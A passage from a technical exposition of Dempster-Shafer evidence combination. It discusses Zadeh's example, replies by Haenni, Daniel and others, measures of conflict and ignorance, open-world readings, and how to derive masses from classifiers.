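Each alternative has drawbacks. Yager's rule loses the doctors' one point of agreement, that a tumour is unlikely, because it raises the plausibility of a tumour to 1. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps that plausibility at 0.02 but doesn't show which of the other two diagnoses is likelier. PCR5 leaves no mass on Θ, so its output looks like a confident report of even odds between those two diagnoses. It also gives tumour about a thirtieth of the mass that either doctor did. Yamada's compromise rule gives the same figures, and Daniel finds this reduction odd because tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

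Dempster's result is also very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Suppose the concussion doctor moves 0.001 from tumour to meningitis. The surviving products are then 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for meningitis and 0.01 × 0.009 = 0.00009 for tumour. After rescaling, meningitis has 0.92 and tumour 0.08. A shift of one thousandth in one doctor's opinion has replaced certainty of a tumour with strong belief in meningitis. (The same tiny divisor can make gradients unstable when engineers train a network through the rule.)

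In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Zadeh (1986) later recast the theory in terms of queries to a relational database and worked out the consequences for the combination rule. The example attracted far more replies than this reformulation did.

### Is the rule at fault, or the model?

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault lies in how Zadeh modelled the doctors. The meningitis doctor puts no mass on any set that contains concussion, so concussion has a plausibility of 0, which in this theory means the doctor has ruled it out completely. The concussion doctor has ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, the patient has neither, so anyone who accepts these inputs should accept that a tumour is the only diagnosis left.

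Ordinary probability theory behaves the same way. If a diagnosis has a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the test results are. If the meningitis doctor's numbers were the prior and the concussion doctor's were the likelihoods, Bayes' rule would also give tumour a probability of 1.

A real doctor who says "99% meningitis, 1% tumour" probably hasn't completely ruled out concussion. If the doctor might be wrong, some mass belongs on Θ. The next table shows what Dempster's rule returns when both doctors have the same small chance of being unreliable.

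| Chance that a doctor is unreliable | Meningitis and concussion, each | Tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.490 | 0.015 |
| 0.1% | 0.471 | 0.057 |
| 0.01% | 0.330 | 0.340 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tumour gets more mass than the other two diagnoses together only if each doctor's chance of error is below about 1 in 20,000. Few doctors or classifiers are that reliable, which strongly supports Haenni's explanation. The user also doesn't need to know the error rate precisely, since 10% and 1% lead to nearly the same conclusion.

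Daniel adds that the numbers may be wrong even if the doctors are excellent, because somebody had to translate their opinions into masses. In Daniel's reconstruction, one doctor meant 0.89 on concussion, 0.01 on tumour and 0.10 on Θ. The other meant 0.80 on meningitis, 0.01 on tumour, 0.05 on "meningitis or tumour" and 0.14 on Θ. Dempster's rule then gives concussion 0.550, meningitis 0.353 and tumour 0.013. This result is unremarkable, although κ is still 0.77.

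Haenni and Hartmann (2005) study partly reliable witnesses, experts and instruments, and note that testimonies very often conflict totally. Dempster's rule is undefined for two totally conflicting reports, because it would require dividing zero by zero. Once the model includes each witness's reliability, as in the example of Betty, Sally and the fallen limb, the rule can combine the reports.

Dependence between the doctors does not explain the result. Under Cattaneo's method, the conflict between them is at least 0.99, and it reaches that minimum when the two tumour claims always coincide. The remaining 0.01 is all on tumour, so rescaling still raises it to 1.

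### When Shafer thinks the rule applies

Shafer and Smets both require sources to be reliable and distinct for Dempster's rule to apply. *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, by Shafer, explains these conditions with a story about coded messages. Betty knows the truth and writes a true but possibly vague message. Sally encodes it with a code drawn at random from a known list, and the receiver doesn't know which one she drew. The receiver decodes the message with every code on the list and gives each resulting statement the probability of its code. If a code produces an impossible statement, Sally can't have used it, so the receiver drops it and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

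Dempster's rule applies the same reasoning to two messages. Sally cannot have used a pair of codes that decodes them into contradictory statements. For Zadeh's doctors, the only possible pair decodes both messages as "tumour", and the messages are assumed to be true.

Shafer requires that Sally draw the two codes independently, and that whoever chooses the messages does so without a systematic bias that would mislead the receiver. The three prisoners puzzle shows how a truthful source can still mislead. One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, each with probability 1/3. Art persuades the guard to name one of the others who will be released, and the guard truthfully names Carl. Combining "not Carl" with the original probabilities by Dempster's rule raises Art's risk to 1/2. But the guard would never have named Art. If he would have chosen at random between Bob and Carl had Art been the one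 to be executed, Art's risk is still 1/3 and Bob's is 2/3. The conflict κ is only 1/3 here, so Art could not have spotted the error by looking for high conflict.

Shafer also distinguishes the reliability of evidence from the frequency of the answer. Betty's 0.9 is how often witnesses like her are right on all sorts of subjects, not how often limbs fall on cars. If the doctor's 0.99 means that 99% of patients like this one have meningitis, it is the chance of the answer itself. Shafer says Dempster's rule is certainly inappropriate for combining several probabilities of this second kind, because the same fact cannot be determined by chance more than once.

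This matters for classifiers, whose class probabilities are usually estimates of the second type. Multiplying two classifiers' probabilities and rescaling can be correct, but only if the classes are equally common and the two sets of features are independent within each class. If one class is more common, both classifiers have already taken that into account, so multiplication counts it twice.

### A physical test of the example

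In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit. Three lamps stand for the three diagnoses, and two sub-circuits stand for the doctors. They used a milder version of the example, with 0.9 in place of 0.99 and 0.1 in place of 0.01. One sub-circuit sends 32.5 milliamps through the meningitis lamp and 3.6 through the tumour lamp, and the other sends the same currents through the concussion and tumour lamps. In a simulation with both switched on, the meningitis, concussion and tumour lamps received 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamps, or shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. For the same diagnoses, PCR6 gives 0.486, 0.486 and 0.028, while Dempster's rule assigns 1 to tumour. They conclude that the experiment invalidates Dempster's result.

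The experiment is weak evidence for averaging, because the circuit was bound to produce an average. Currents that meet in one lamp add up, and adding two sets of currents and dividing by the total is averaging. An equally physical set-up with light filters gives the same result as Dempster's rule. Suppose a beam has equal amounts of red, green and blue light. One filter passes 90% of the red, 10% of the blue and no green, and another passes 90% of the green, 10% of the blue and no red. The light that gets through both filters is entirely blue. Whether two doctors are more like lamps wired together or filters in a row depends on what their reports mean, which can't be learned from either device.

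### When one source dictates the answer

Avoiding Dempster's rule whenever κ is large would prevent its use in Zadeh's example, where κ is very high, but this precaution can fail in other cases. Tchamova and Dezert constructed one in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2012).

In terms of the animal photographs, source 1 gives 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to {cat, dog}. Source 2 gives 0.8 to fox, 0.1 to {cat, dog} and 0.1 to Θ. Fox is incompatible with everything source 1 supports, so κ = 0.8. The conjunctive combination leaves 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 on cat and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on {cat, dog}. Dividing by 1 − κ = 0.2 gives 0.7 and 0.3, the same masses as source 1.

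If source 2 instead gives fox only 0.05 and moves the rest to Θ, κ falls to 0.05, but the result is still 0.7 and 0.3. Every set that source 2 supports, other than fox, contains both cat and dog, so the rule multiplies both of source 1's masses by 1 − κ and then divides them by 1 − κ. Fifty more sources identical to source 2 would not change the result. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of source 1.

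PCR5's result does depend on source 2. When source 2 assigns 0.8 to fox, PCR5 gives cat 0.40, {cat, dog} 0.13 and fox 0.47. When it assigns 0.05 to fox, the result is cat 0.698, {cat, dog} 0.298 and fox 0.004.

Haenni's reply also applies to this case. Source 1 ruled out fox by giving it a plausibility of 0, and source 2 gives no information about cat versus dog, so source 2 has nothing left to contribute. Tchamova and Dezert anticipated this defence and rejected it as fallacious, arguing that it treats one source's partial knowledge as absolute truth and then adjusts the other source to fit.

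Tchamova and Dezert's complaint about partial knowledge is fair, but it applies to the zero in source 1's report. They take the zero to mean that source 1 has offered no support for fox. In Dempster-Shafer theory, it means that source 1 has excluded fox, and a source that merely lacks support for fox should put mass on a set that contains it. If source 1 has a 10% chance of being unreliable, its masses become 0.63 on cat, 0.27 on {cat, dog} and 0.1 on Θ, and the combined result no longer depends on source 1 alone. Dempster's rule then gives cat 0.45, {cat, dog} 0.23, fox 0.29 and Θ 0.04 in the high-conflict version. In the low-conflict version, fox gets only 0.005.

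Dempster-Shafer theory lets a single source exclude an answer for good, but gives no result when two sources exclude each other's answers. The paper also claims to prove that this makes the whole theory contradictory, but the two properties are consistent. Two sources that are certain of different things cannot both be reliable, so a rule that assumes they are gives no result. Probability theory likewise leaves the probability given an impossible event undefined.

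The example still shows a practical danger that Zadeh's does not, because one source can overrule the rest even when κ is as low as 0.05. A user who monitors only κ will miss this. It is better to check every input for answers with a plausibility of 0 and ask whether the source has grounds to exclude them. A plausibility near 0 distorts the result almost as much. If Zadeh's doctors each gave the other's diagnosis a mass of one millionth instead of 0, Dempster's rule would still return 0.98 for tumour.

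### Why κ grows when sources agree

Smets's rule leaves κ on the empty set as a warning, but with many sources the warning goes off by itself. Suppose ten sources report exactly the same thing: 0.6 on cat, 0.2 on dog and 0.2 on Θ. They agree fully. With n such sources, cat keeps 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ, dog keeps 0.4ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ and Θ keeps 0.2ⁿ. The empty set has the rest:

| Number of identical sources | Empty-set mass |
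|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.99 |

Ten sources in complete agreement produce more empty-set mass than the two opposed sources in the conflict case, which produce 0.81. Researchers call the empty set absorbing because mass that reaches it never leaves. Dempster's rule hides this problem by rescaling, and gives cat 0.999 for the ten sources.

Martin calls the conflict between a source and copies of itself its auto-conflict, and notes that it can only grow with the number of copies. It comes from the source's own divided support. A source with 0.8 on cat and 0.2 on Θ has no auto-conflict, however many copies there are, because cat and Θ are compatible. A fixed alarm threshold on κ therefore cannot work across different numbers of sources. For the divided source above, a threshold of 0.5 would not set off the alarm with two copies but always would with five.

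### Keeping conflict as an alarm

Lefèvre and Elouedi's mixture of Smets's and Dempster's rules avoids this growth. With many sources, its weight D is the largest distance between any two of them:

m(A) = D × m∩(A) + (1 − D) × m⊕(A),

where m⊕ is Dempster's result. Dempster's rule leaves nothing on the empty set, so the alarm is simply D × κ. For the ten identical sources D = 0 and the alarm is 0. In the conflict case it is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73.

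In the first test, five sources all favored the same answer, giving it masses between 0.50 and 0.60. The conjunctive rule put a mass of 0.93 on the empty set, while the new rule put 0.11 there. Adding a sixth source that gave this answer no mass raised the conjunctive rule's figure only to 0.99, but raised the new rule's to 0.56.

Adding the sixth source also changed the answer. Under the new rule, the mass on the favoured answer fell from 0.66 to almost 0, and another answer led with 0.43. This is Tchamova and Dezert's veto again, since the sixth source had given the favoured answer a plausibility of 0. The alarm makes the reversal visible, but the user should not act on the masses that come with it.

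The other tests used randomly generated sources on a frame of three answers, averaged over 100 runs. As the largest distance between sources grew, the new rule's alarm rose almost in a straight line from 0 to about 0.8. The conjunctive rule's alarm started at 0.5 or more even for similar sources and was soon close to 1. In the last test, Lefèvre and Elouedi split 20 sources into two groups, with identical sources within each group. The alarm was 0 when all 20 were in one group and at its maximum for every other split. A split of 19 to 1 therefore gave the same alarm as an even split, because D depends only on the most distant pair. Lefèvre and Elouedi suggest averaging the distances instead.

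A vacuous source, which has no evidence, can also set off the rule's conflict alarm. It contradicts none of the other sources, so adding one to the ten identical sources leaves the conjunctive and Dempster results unchanged. But its distance from the others is 0.55, so D rises from 0 to 0.55 and the alarm from 0 to 0.49. This cannot happen with only two sources, because κ is zero if either is vacuous. Martin has proposed a measure of conflict that is zero whenever one of the two sources is vacuous, and using it in place of the distance would remove the fault.

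The second weakness is that the alarm can miss ambiguous inputs. If a photograph is ambiguous, every classifier may report 0.45 for cat and 0.45 for dog. The distances between the reports are then 0, and so is the alarm, although the evidence is evenly divided between cat and dog. The alarm detects disagreement between sources, so a user also needs a measure of the division within each source.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

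*A protocol for selecting a rule of combination* (El-Mahassni, 2019) uses three questions to choose a rule for merging reports from cyber-attack sensors. If the true attack may be missing from the frame, the analyst uses Smets's rule. If the frame is complete but at least one sensor is unreliable, the analyst uses the union of the sensors' claims. If the frame is complete and the sensors are reliable but conflict, the analyst uses Yager's rule. The analyst uses Dempster's rule only when the sensors do not conflict at all.

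In El-Mahassni's worked example, two sensors report on three possible attacks, and the conflict κ is 0.17. When the mass on each set is shared equally among its members, Dempster's and Smets's rules make the second attack most likely, by 0.43 to 0.42. The union rule ranks the first highest, by 0.38 to 0.37, and Yager's rule gives a tie at 0.39. El-Mahassni admits that such small gaps may not matter much, but a system that always picks the highest number would act differently depending on the rule.

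The protocol covers the right things, except whether the sensors are distinct. Its final step is less convincing because almost any real combination has some conflict, so an analyst who follows the protocol will almost never reach Dempster's rule. If the frame is complete and the sensors are reliable, the analyst will usually end up with Yager's rule, which makes conflict look like ignorance. Daniel would also raise the opposite objection, that Dempster's rule is unsafe when sources are unreliable or highly dependent, even if κ is 0.

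It is better to start from the cause of the conflict than from its size:

| Likely cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sources describe different objects | Confirm that the reports concern the same input | Do not combine them |
| A source excludes answers that it never considered | Look for plausibilities of 0, or close to it | Move some mass to Θ first |
| A known source is unreliable | Compare its past answers with labelled examples | Discount it, then use Dempster's rule |
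| Some unknown source is unreliable | Records are missing, but at least one source must be right | Use the disjunctive rule or Dubois and Prade's |
| The sources share evidence | Trace their data, sensors and training | Use the cautious rule or averaging |
| The true answer is missing from the frame | Sources with good records clash on some inputs | Use Smets's rule or add a catch-all answer |
| There are many sources | κ is high but the distances are small | Use an alarm that allows for their number |

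Discounting works best when the reliabilities come from information other than the conflict itself. Estimating them from the distances between sources fails for Zadeh's doctors, as it did for the conflict case, because each doctor gets a reliability of 0.01 and the combination leaves 0.98 on Θ. The result also depends on the formula that turns distance into reliability. Martin suggests (1 − dᵏ)^(1/k) for a source at distance d from the others, with k left to the user. In the conflict case, k = 1 is the version that left 0.83 on Θ, while k = 2 leaves only 0.44. Estimating reliabilities from labelled examples avoids this arbitrary choice.

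Martin describes a rule for cases with too many sources to check individually. It assumes that most of them are reliable. The rule groups the claims by the set they support, combines the claims in each group, and discounts each result by multiplying its mass by the group's share of all the claims. Suppose nine sources each put 0.6 on cat and one puts 0.9 on dog, with the rest on Θ. The cat group gets 0.90 and the dog group 0.09, so κ is 0.08 instead of the 0.90 that Smets's rule would give. This discounting is harmful if the lone source has the clear view.

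When sources share evidence, the cautious rule can combine them only if every source puts some mass on Θ. It therefore cannot combine the opinions of Zadeh's doctors as they stand, although averaging can. When sources are partly reliable and the extent of their dependence is unknown, Daniel calls the choice of rule "quite questionable" and recommends none.

The hardest cause of conflict to confirm is that the true answer is missing from the set of candidates. An unreliable source usually disagrees with all the others while they agree among themselves, and labelled examples can corroborate that it is unreliable. But if the only candidates are cat, dog and fox, several good classifiers may scatter their support over all three for either a blurred cat or a wolf. If the masses are identical in both cases, no combination rule can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires further information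 about the input, such as how far it lies from the training data.

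## Choosing a score for conflict and a score for ignorance

The obvious scores are κ for conflict and the mass on Θ for ignorance, and both work in the running example. However, κ also rises when sources agree with each other but each divides its mass among incompatible hypotheses, and the mass on Θ can be zero for a source that provides almost no information.

### Conflict within a source and between sources

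Suppose two sources each give 0.5 to cat and 0.5 to dog. They agree completely, yet κ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the second source is instead certain of cat, κ is still 0.5. *New Approach to Conflicts within and between Belief Functions* (Daniel, 2009) gives the example of two people who believe that a die is fair. Each gives 1/6 to every face, and κ is 5/6. When two sources both spread their belief evenly over n answers, κ is (n − 1)/n, so the same κ can mean different things for a classifier with ten classes and one with a thousand.

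Daniel argues that κ mixes internal conflict, where a single mass function supports incompatible answers, with external conflict, which is between sources. For two sources, κ is at most the sum of their internal conflicts and the conflict between them. Daniel has no exact formula for splitting κ, but bounds a source's internal conflict between half and all of the κ it produces when combined with a copy of itself.

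In the conflict case, neither source conflicts with a copy of itself, so the whole 0.81 lies between them. The milder version of Zadeh's example, with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, is less clear-cut. Its κ is 0.99, and each doctor produces a κ of 0.18 with a copy of himself, so each has an internal conflict between 0.09 and 0.18. That leaves at least 0.99 − 0.36 = 0.63 between the doctors. (Daniel gives 0.81, which holds only if both internal conflicts are as small as possible.)

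Daniel also proposes a direct measure of internal conflict:

internal conflict = 1 − the largest plausibility of any single answer.

If all of a source's evidence is correct, every set it supports contains the true answer, so that answer has a plausibility of 1. If even the most plausible answer has a plausibility below 1, some of the evidence must be wrong. The measure gives 0.5 for the source split evenly between cat and dog, 0 for each source in the conflict case and 0.05 for each source in the ignorance case.

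Internal conflict has to be computed before the sources are combined, because combining them can create it. In the conflict case, the result of Dempster's rule has an internal conflict of 0.47, although neither source had any.

### Measuring the distance between sources

Weiru Liu's 2006 remedy was to report κ together with the distance between the two sources' betting probabilities. A source's betting probabilities come from dividing the mass it gives each set equally among the set's members. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of answers. Daniel proves that this equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each single answer.

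In the conflict case, source 1 has betting probabilities of 0.933 for cat and 0.033 each for dog and fox. Source 2 has the same numbers with cat and dog exchanged. The probabilities differ by 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so the distance is 0.9 and Liu's pair is (0.81, 0.9). The two identical, evenly divided sources get (0.5, 0), where the distance of 0 means they don't disagree.

Neither number is enough alone. A source that puts 0.9 on cat is at a distance of 0.6 from a vacuous source, which has no evidence to disagree with, but their κ is 0. Jousselme's distance, which Martin and Lefèvre and Elouedi use, has the same weakness. It compares the masses directly:

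d = √(½ × the sum over all A, B of D(A, B) × Δ(A) × Δ(B)),

where Δ(A) = m₁(A) − m₂(A), and D(A, B) is the number of answers that A and B share divided by the number in either. For the cat source and the vacuous one, Δ is 0.9 on cat and −0.9 on Θ, and D between those two sets is 1/3. The distance is √0.54 = 0.73.

Martin therefore requires a conflict measure to be zero whenever one source's claims are included in the other's. His measure multiplies Jousselme's distance by 1 − δ, where δ is the degree of inclusion. In the "light" version, δ is the share of one source's sets that fit inside at least one of the other's, taking whichever direction gives the larger share. This removes the false alarm from a vacuous source, but it also hides real conflict. In the conflict case, both sources have some mass on Θ and every set fits inside Θ, so δ = 1 and the conflict is 0. The "strict" version pairs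 every set of one source with every set of the other, and δ is the share of pairs in which the first source's set fits inside the second's, again in whichever direction gives the larger share. In the conflict case, two of the four pairs qualify, so δ = 0.5 and the conflict is 0.45. Both versions calculate δ by counting sets, regardless of their mass. Two sources that put all their mass on different animals have a conflict of 1, but moving a thousandth of each source's mass to Θ cuts the strict version to about 0.5.

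Daniel argues, against Liu, that sources can differ in opinion without conflicting. One source might give 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to dog, and another 0.8 to cat and 0.2 to dog, so both favour cat. If the second source instead gives 0.40 to cat, 0.45 to dog and 0.15 to Θ, the two favour different animals. Yet κ and the betting distance are both higher for the first pair, which agrees on cat.

Daniel's later measures remove each source's internal conflict before comparing the sources. Daniel (2011), in *Non-conflicting and Conflicting Parts of Belief Functions*, proves that on a frame of two answers, every mass function that leaves some plausibility for both can be produced by combining two simpler ones with Dempster's rule. One has no internal conflict and the other supports both answers equally. For example, cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and Θ 0.1 splits into a part with 3/7 on cat and 4/7 on Θ, and a part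 with 3/7 on each animal and 1/7 on Θ. Only the first part favours one animal over the other, so only that part can oppose another source. On larger frames the non-conflicting part still exists, but Daniel only conjectures that the other part does.

The non-conflicting part is easy to compute on any frame. The first step is to divide the plausibility of each single answer by the largest one and rank the answers by the result. The top answer then gets a mass equal to its lead over the second, the set of the top two gets the second's lead over the third, and so on, with the remainder going to Θ. *An Idea on Consonant Conflicts between Belief Functions* (Daniel, 2015) defines the conflict between two sources as the κ of their non-conflicting parts.

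| Two sources on {cat, dog, fox} | κ | Betting distance | κ of non-conflicting parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cat 0.5, dog 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict case | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Ignorance case | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 0.9, Θ 0.1 and a vacuous source | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cat 0.6, dog 0.4 and cat 0.8, dog 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cat 0.6, dog 0.4 and cat 0.40, dog 0.45, Θ 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

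The score in the last column separates opposition from mere difference better than Liu's pair does. It detects ambiguous inputs poorly on its own, because it is zero when every source is equally divided between cat and dog. To catch ambiguity, a user should also compute each source's internal conflict.

Conflict can also be present when κ is zero. In one of Daniel's examples, restated with animals, source 1 puts mass 0.7 on {cat, dog} and 0.3 on {cat, fox}, while source 2 puts all its mass on {dog, fox}. Each of source 1's sets shares an animal with source 2's set, so κ = 0. But both of source 1's sets contain cat, which source 2 excludes. Combining source 1 with itself puts 0.42 on cat, all of which conflicts with source 2. *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions* (Daniel and Kratochvíl, 2021) studies such hidden conflicts. The measure based on non-conflicting parts gives 0.3 here, so it detects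 the conflict. Hidden conflict cannot arise when sources put mass only on single answers and Θ, as many classifiers do.

### Mass on Θ and nonspecificity

The mass on Θ is the simplest score for ignorance. In evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output evidence counts, the score called vacuity is this same mass. Its weakness is that it ignores every set smaller than the whole frame. Nonspecificity, which Dubois and Prade introduced, counts them all according to size:

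N(m) = the sum of m(A) × log₂|A| over all non-empty sets A,

where |A| is the number of answers in A. Mass on a single answer contributes nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0. Mass on a pair contributes one bit for each unit of mass, and mass on the three-animal frame contributes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

| Mass function on {cat, dog, fox} | Mass on Θ | Nonspecificity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | 1 | 1.585 |
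| {cat, dog} 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat 0.5, dog 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 0.9, Θ 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Cat 0.05, dog 0.05, Θ 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.43 |

The two scores differ on the second row, which could come from a source that has seen only a collar. The collar rules out fox but gives no evidence to separate cat from dog. Nonspecificity reflects this partial information, but the mass on Θ does not.

The difference matters more with many classes. Suppose a source's only evidence is that a photograph does not show one particular class out of a hundred. All its mass is on the set of the other 99 classes, so its mass on Θ is 0, but its nonspecificity is 6.63 bits out of a possible 6.64. A user who relies on the mass on Θ would treat this source as well informed.

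Nonspecificity has the opposite fault. With a hundred classes, a source that puts 0.85 on cat and 0.15 on Θ has a nonspecificity of 1.00 bit, the same as one that puts all its mass on "cat or dog". The first has no evidence for how to assign 15% of its belief, while the second has narrowed the answer to two familiar classes. For finding unfamiliar inputs, the mass on Θ is the more direct score, as long as the sources don't put much mass on other large sets. If a classifier puts mass only on single answers and Θ, the choice doesn't matter, because nonspecificity is then the mass on Θ multiplied by log₂ n, where n is the number of classes.

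The combination rule affects both scores. Dubois and Prade's rule moves the 0.81 of conflicting mass in the conflict case to {cat, dog}, which raises the nonspecificity of the result to 0.83 bits although both sources had strong evidence. Yager's rule raises it to 1.30 bits, slightly above the 1.29 bits that rule gives in the ignorance case. Both scores should therefore be computed from the masses before the rule reassigns the conflict.

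### Where an unknown class shows up

Suppose the photograph shows a wolf and the frame is still {cat, dog, fox}. Two rival accounts differ on where evidence of a new class should appear. The closed-world reading assumes the frame is complete, so when the animal is unlike any known class, a source can only leave its mass on Θ. On Smets's open-world reading, the truth may lie outside the frame, and mass on the empty set indicates this.

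Smets (1992), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, describes two ways in which mass reaches the empty set, the first of which is contradiction. Suppose someone puts 0.9 on dog and 0.1 on Θ, and then learns that the animal is not a dog. The 0.1 moves to {cat, fox}, and the 0.9 moves to the empty set because dog has been ruled out. Dempster's rule would rescale the remaining 0.1 to 1, making "cat or fox" certain.

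Smets has two arguments against rescaling. The first is that plausibility is the most support an answer could ever receive, so the plausibility of "cat or fox" should not rise from 0.1 to 1. Smets admits that this depends on how one defines plausibility. The second is that if a person picks one of two mass functions at random, averaging the two and then learning "not a dog" should give the same result as learning it first and averaging afterwards. Smets proves that the results match only if the lost mass is not shared out among the remaining answers. The second argument is weakened by the fact that ordinary conditional probability fails the same test. There, learning "not a dog" also changes the odds of which of the two was picked, so the original weights no longer apply.

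The second reason belief ends up on the empty set is that the list of possible answers is incomplete. People can list only the answers they think of, and in doing so they implicitly assume that the true answer is among them. Belief that would have gone to the missing answers then goes to the empty set.

Conflict between sources and an answer missing from the list can both put mass on the empty set, and the amount of mass doesn't show which one caused it. If two people each believe that a die is fair, combining their beliefs puts 5/6 of the mass on the empty set. Under the open-world reading, which takes this mass as evidence of an unlisted answer, the die would probably have landed on none of its six faces. *Reasoning with Mass Distributions* rejects that reading for a similar reason. It treats the empty-set mass as a sign that the experts' observations were inconsistent, and rescales the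 remaining mass so that belief in the consistent observations isn't weakened.

Daniel's analysis explains the die example. The empty-set mass includes the conflict within each source and the conflict between sources, and only the remainder could belong to an unlisted answer. Both kinds of conflict are present even when the frame is complete, and they grow as sources are added.

Adding a catch-all answer, "other", shows what the open-world reading assumes. Suppose one source finds the wolf dog-like, the other finds it fox-like, and neither can rule out an unknown animal. They put 0.9 on {dog, other} and 0.9 on {fox, other}. These sets share only "other", which gets 0.81. Without "other", Smets's rule would put this mass on the empty set, so treating that mass as belief in a new class assumes that no source ever rules one out. If the sources look at an ambiguous cat and report {cat, other}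 and {dog, other} with the same masses, "other" again gets 0.81, which is wrong because the animal is a cat. A source with good reason to exclude unknown animals should put its mass on {cat} alone. If the other source supports {dog} alone, the conflicting mass goes to the empty set, where it can't be mistaken for belief in a new class.

Skau, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Open World Dempster-Shafer Using Complementary Sets*, built this distinction into the masses. A source can put mass on a set of answers, or on "anything except" a set, which includes answers nobody has listed. If one source supports "A or B" and another supports C, the product of their masses counts as contradiction. If one supports "anything except A" and the other "anything except B or C", the product goes to "none of A, B or C", meaning the answer is missing from the list. In the paper's worked example, the ordinary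 empty-set mass is 0.07, of which 0.03 is contradiction and 0.04 is belief in a missing answer.

They also tried the method on the iris dataset, which has measurements of flowers from three species. They trained one detector on each species alone. A detector that accepts a flower puts all its mass on its own species, and one that rejects it puts all its mass on anything except that species. If all three reject a flower, the combined mass goes to "none of the three", and if two accept it, to contradiction. This works because each detector can reject an input. An ordinary classifier that divides its probability among the listed classes gives no such negative evidence, and later processing cannot supply it.

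Under the closed-world reading, mass on Θ = {cat, dog, fox} means that the animal is one of those three, which is false for a wolf. Skau and colleagues therefore distinguish this mass from a truly vacuous belief, which would allow any answer. El-Mahassni warns that treating an incomplete frame as complete can lead an analyst to misidentify a cyber-attack that is not in the library.

The mass on Θ is still a better score than the empty-set mass for flagging unfamiliar inputs, as long as the user takes it to mean "little evidence" and not "one of the listed classes". An ambiguous photograph that gives strong evidence for two animals raises the empty-set mass but leaves the mass on Θ low. In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored conflict and ignorance separately and found that hallucinations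 went with high conflict, while failures on out-of-distribution inputs went with high ignorance. Neither score helps if both sources mistake the wolf for a dog. If each puts 0.9 on dog and 0.1 on Θ, κ is 0 and the combined mass on Θ is 0.01.

### What to record for each input

A system that combines several sources should store three things for each input: κ before rescaling, the ignorance before any conflict is added to it, and the combined masses. The ignorance is the product of the sources' masses on Θ, for example 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the conflict case. Under Yager's rule, the final mass on Θ is this product plus κ. Sulc (2026) points out in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* that the two terms can be read separately, which shows why the total is high.

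Sulc's results show why the total mass on Θ is not enough. Sulc trained a network with three output heads on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and combined the heads by Yager's rule. On the 10% of test images that human annotators disagreed on most, the average mass on Θ was 0.044. It was 0.005 for a similar network that used Dempster's rule, which never moves conflict to Θ. Most of the 0.044 was therefore probably conflict, although the score is meant to express ignorance. Each network was trained only once for this comparison.

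With three or more sources, the conflict and ignorance terms stay separate only if the system stores the conjunctive combination, as Yager proposed. Otherwise, for the three sources that support cat, dog and cat in turn, the last step gives 0.082 for ignorance and 0.081 for conflict, instead of the correct 0.001 and 0.891.

The next table shows the record for four pairs of sources. The combined masses are those of Dempster's rule.

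| Two sources | κ | Ignorance | Combined masses | Internal conflict of each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict case | 0.81 | 0.01 | Cat 0.474, dog 0.474, Θ 0.053 | 0 |
| Both cat 0.45, dog 0.45, Θ 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.01 | Cat 0.492, dog 0.492, Θ 0.017 | 0.45 |
| Ignorance case | 0.005 | 0.81 | Cat 0.093, dog 0.093, Θ 0.814 | 0.05 |
| Both dog 0.9, Θ 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | Dog 0.99, Θ 0.01 | 0 |

A user can recover the results of Smets's and Yager's rules from κ and the Dempster masses. Multiplying each mass by 1 − κ gives back the conjunctive combination, and the user then assigns κ to the empty set for Smets's rule or to Θ for Yager's. κ and the Dempster masses are not enough to recover the results of Dubois and Prade's rule or PCR5.

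The combined masses in the first two rows are nearly the same, although the sources disagree in the first and agree in the second. The last column distinguishes the two cases, but its values can't be computed from the combined result. If storage allows, the system should also keep each source's masses. Otherwise it should at least record each source's internal conflict and the number of sources, since that number affects both κ and the ignorance.

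## Getting evidence from distances and from a classifier's last layer

The two sources in the running example came with masses, but a trained network does not supply any. For each input, it computes features, which are the numbers in its last hidden layer, and turns them into a probability for each class. Two established methods derive masses from such a network. One measures how far the input is from stored examples of each class, and the other treats every feature as evidence for or against each class.

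### Prototypes as sources of evidence

In 2000 Denœux proposed a classifier that stores a set of prototypes, or typical points, and treats each one as a separate source. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, restate how it works. The classifier measures the distance d from the input to a prototype and converts it into a degree of support:

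s = α × exp(−γd²).

α, between 0 and 1, is the most support the prototype can give, and γ sets how quickly the support fades with distance. The prototype puts mass s on its class and the remaining 1 − s on Θ. A prototype that belongs partly to several classes divides s among them. Dempster's rule then combines the mass functions of all the prototypes. Training adjusts α, γ, and the prototypes' positions and class memberships.

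The next table uses one cat prototype and one dog prototype, with α = 0.95 and γ = 1.

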